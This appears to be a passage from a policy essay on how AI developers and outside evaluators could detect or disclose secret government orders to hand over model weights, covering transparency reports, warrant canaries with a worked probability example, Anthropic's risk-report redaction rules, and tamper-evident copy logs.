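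For the hypothetical developer, the conditions on location would provide the most protection relative to the effort they require. They would close two of the four routes, and the developer would only have to move some work between sites and change one rule about approvals. The developer would still need RAND's security levels to defend against hackers, and could use a narrow public statement about American orders to inform people of the remaining route.

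### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

All five designs depend on someone outside the company knowing whether the weights have left it, but a secret order can prevent the company from disclosing that they have.

Many technology companies publish transparency reports that count the demands they receive. These reports suit companies that get thousands of requests for user data, but they work badly for weights, because a single demand is enough to obtain them. American law also restricts how precisely companies can report the number of secret orders. A company that receives national security letters or orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act may publish their numbers only in wide bands, such as 0 to 499, which would hide a single order.

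A warrant canary is a statement that a company repeats regularly for as long as it is true, such as "no government has ever ordered us to hand over model weights". If an order arrives, the company stops repeating the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one.

Canaries rest on the legal theory that a government may forbid a company to speak but cannot force it to lie. Relying on this theory is risky because a judge could decide that a planned silence is a disclosure like any other, and some secrecy laws might also cover a statement that no order exists. British secrecy rules required Apple to get permission to discuss its notice even with the American government, so a London office would be a poor place to publish a canary.

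A missing canary is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer receives an order for its weights in a given year. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the canary disappears. If it doesn't, there is still a 3% chance, because a lawyer grows cautious or someone redesigns the website. The probability that a missing canary means an order is:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.018 ÷ 0.0474 = 0.38, or 38%

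With these invented figures, the canary's disappearance raises the probability from 2% to 38%, which justifies asking questions but doesn't prove anything. If the canary stays, the probability falls to about 0.2%, so it is more useful as reassurance than as an alarm. An alarm would also probably come after the company had handed over the file.

The word "access" could also be ambiguous in a canary, because developers let governments test their models and a reader might not know whether access includes a copy of the weights. A useful canary would refer to the weights themselves, encryption keys, and any software that could export the weights.

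### What evaluators can learn under a secret order

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's systems might learn more than the public can. Anthropic's scaling policy shows how extensive that access could be and where a secret order would block it.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It may redact passages for several reasons, including national security restrictions, but promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. External reviewers get a fuller version, from which Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. A secret order to hand over weights would fall under this exception.

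Reviewers are not allowed to publish any national security matters they learn of, but they can say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them affects their disagreements with Anthropic. A reviewer who knew of an order could in theory write that a redaction was important without revealing what it covered, though a court might also object to that if the hint was clear enough.

A secret order would also make two other promises hard to keep. Anthropic shares the complete, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. It would have to leave out an order that only a handful of people may know about, so the report would be incomplete. Anthropic has also promised to report noteworthy departures from the security measures it describes. If an order made it weaken a control, it could not openly report the change. But a single copy of the weights made through the normal procedure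 might not count as a departure.

Anthropic requires external review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether external review is now required.

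Developers and evaluators could prepare for secret orders. Before one arrives, the developer can lawfully describe how it stores the weights, explain which governments have power over it and agree to let the evaluator inspect the records of every copy. After an order arrives, the developer may have to refuse a question, but it should be very reluctant to answer falsely, because the evaluator would publish the falsehood as a finding. The two could agree beforehand on a standard reply for anything the law prevents the developer from discussing. The developer would use it for trivial matters as well as serious ones, so that the reply alone reveals little.

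The evaluator can then base the rating on what it has confirmed. If the developer can't show complete copying records for the past six months, it does not get the rating for that period, whatever the reason. The developer has disclosed nothing, and readers know not to rely on an old certificate.

Tamper-evident records would make this stricter. Each entry in such a log includes a short fingerprint computed from all the earlier entries, so changing or deleting an old entry alters every fingerprint after it. If the developer gives the evaluator the latest fingerprint every week, it can't later delete the record of a copy without the evaluator noticing. It could still withhold an entry, but the evaluator would see the gap. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and those logs could be used to build such records.

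An administrator under orders could bypass the log, like any other control that a company operates itself, by copying the weights through a route it does not record, such as removing a disk from a running server. The evaluator would need people or sensors in the building to catch this, but the government that issued the order could tell the company to keep them out.
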